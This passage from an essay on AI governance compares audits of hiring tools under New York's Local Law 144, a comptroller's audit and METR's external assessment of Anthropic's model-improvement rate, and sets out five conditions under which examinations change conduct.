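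The public sentence was literally consistent with the central estimate, so a reader who had only that sentence could not have found the problem. Similarly, the screening firm could tell customers that "fewer than 5% of suitable applicants score below the threshold" when its own estimate was 4.9% and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. An assessor needs the internal estimate and its uncertainty to catch this. Anthropic deserves some credit for recording its doubts and showing them to METR.

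In November METR published its own assessment of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times.

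Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers might want that evidence to check the choices on which the estimate depends. For instance, when METR included other developers' models in one calculation, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times, and METR had more than one possible explanation for the difference.

A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She declined to provide the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

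That is a reasonable objection to publishing the evidence, but a weaker one to showing it to a public body in confidence. AISI and Anthropic had already arranged different levels of access to sensitive transcripts after the July incident. Without a similar arrangement here, the committee has to trust METR's judgement of the evidence Anthropic chose to redact.

### The case that governance is for show

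Some critics think much of this work is for show, because organisations write policies, commission audits and publish reports but nobody has to change anything. Mumtaz and colleagues use the term "governance theatre" for policies and documents that multiply without enforcement. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the journalist Hilke Schellmann said of Local Law 144, "It looks like we're regulating AI", although few companies complied. At the time, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, but two of those companies had since removed theirs.

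Publishing audit results can also expose an employer to more legal risk than publishing nothing. A published impact ratio of 0.75 gives lawyers evidence against the employer, while an employer that publishes nothing risks a fine that the city has rarely pursued. The law also does little for applicants. None of the audit reports in the Cornell study contained enough information for a job seeker to decide whether to avoid the tool, and nobody has to publish comparable figures for the human recruiters who would replace it.

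The criticism fits Local Law 144 well, but it understates how useful records can be later. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations because employers had published their audits. METR could challenge Anthropic's public wording because the company had written a franker private version. In both cases, the documents had little effect until someone checked them against a standard.

### When examinations change conduct

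Some of the best evidence on how to make audits work comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

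The result may not fully apply to AI, because a pollution reading is either above or below a legal limit, while auditors of hiring tools have much more freedom. New York's rules largely leave them to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

The experiment and the AI cases suggest five conditions that help an examination change conduct. None of the AI cases meets all five:

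| Condition | Local Law 144 bias audit | Comptroller's audit | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually no direct access to the vendor's system or training data | Officials, procedures, complaint records and test calls | Internal data, documents and staff |
| Independence | Auditor has no financial stake, but the employer hires them | A state body examining a city department | No fee, but access is voluntary |
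| Clear standard | A formula without a pass mark | The law and the department's own procedures | For the August report, the company's private figures |
| Publication | On the employer's website, if it decides the law applies | Public report | Public report with redactions |
| Power to act | City can impose fines but rarely has | Can recommend but not compel | None |

Formal power clearly isn't enough. The city could fine employers throughout the audit period, but it seldom looked for violations. The Comptroller could only recommend changes, yet the department accepted most of them after a public report described specific failures. METR has no formal power either, but a parliamentary committee was asking questions within about three weeks of METR's November report. Publicity can evidently get bodies with more authority involved, though the department's promises and the committee's letter are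 still early steps.

One employer in the Cornell study said it had responded to Local Law 144 by no longer using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. That eliminates any bias the tools introduced, but it makes hiring fairer only if the people who replaced them are less biased.

The employer in the screening example could act without waiting for a regulator. It could choose the reviewer itself, rather than leave that to the firm, and write the other conditions into its contract. The reviewer would get the logs and the right to rerun tests, and would check the tool against the firm's own limit, which allows no more than 5% of suitable CVs to score below 60. The employer would publish the result where applicants could find it. If the tool failed, it would be suspended until a corrected version passed. With the edited instructions, 9% of suitable CVs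 scored below 60, so a review in late February would have stopped the tool before it scored the applicant on 9 March.
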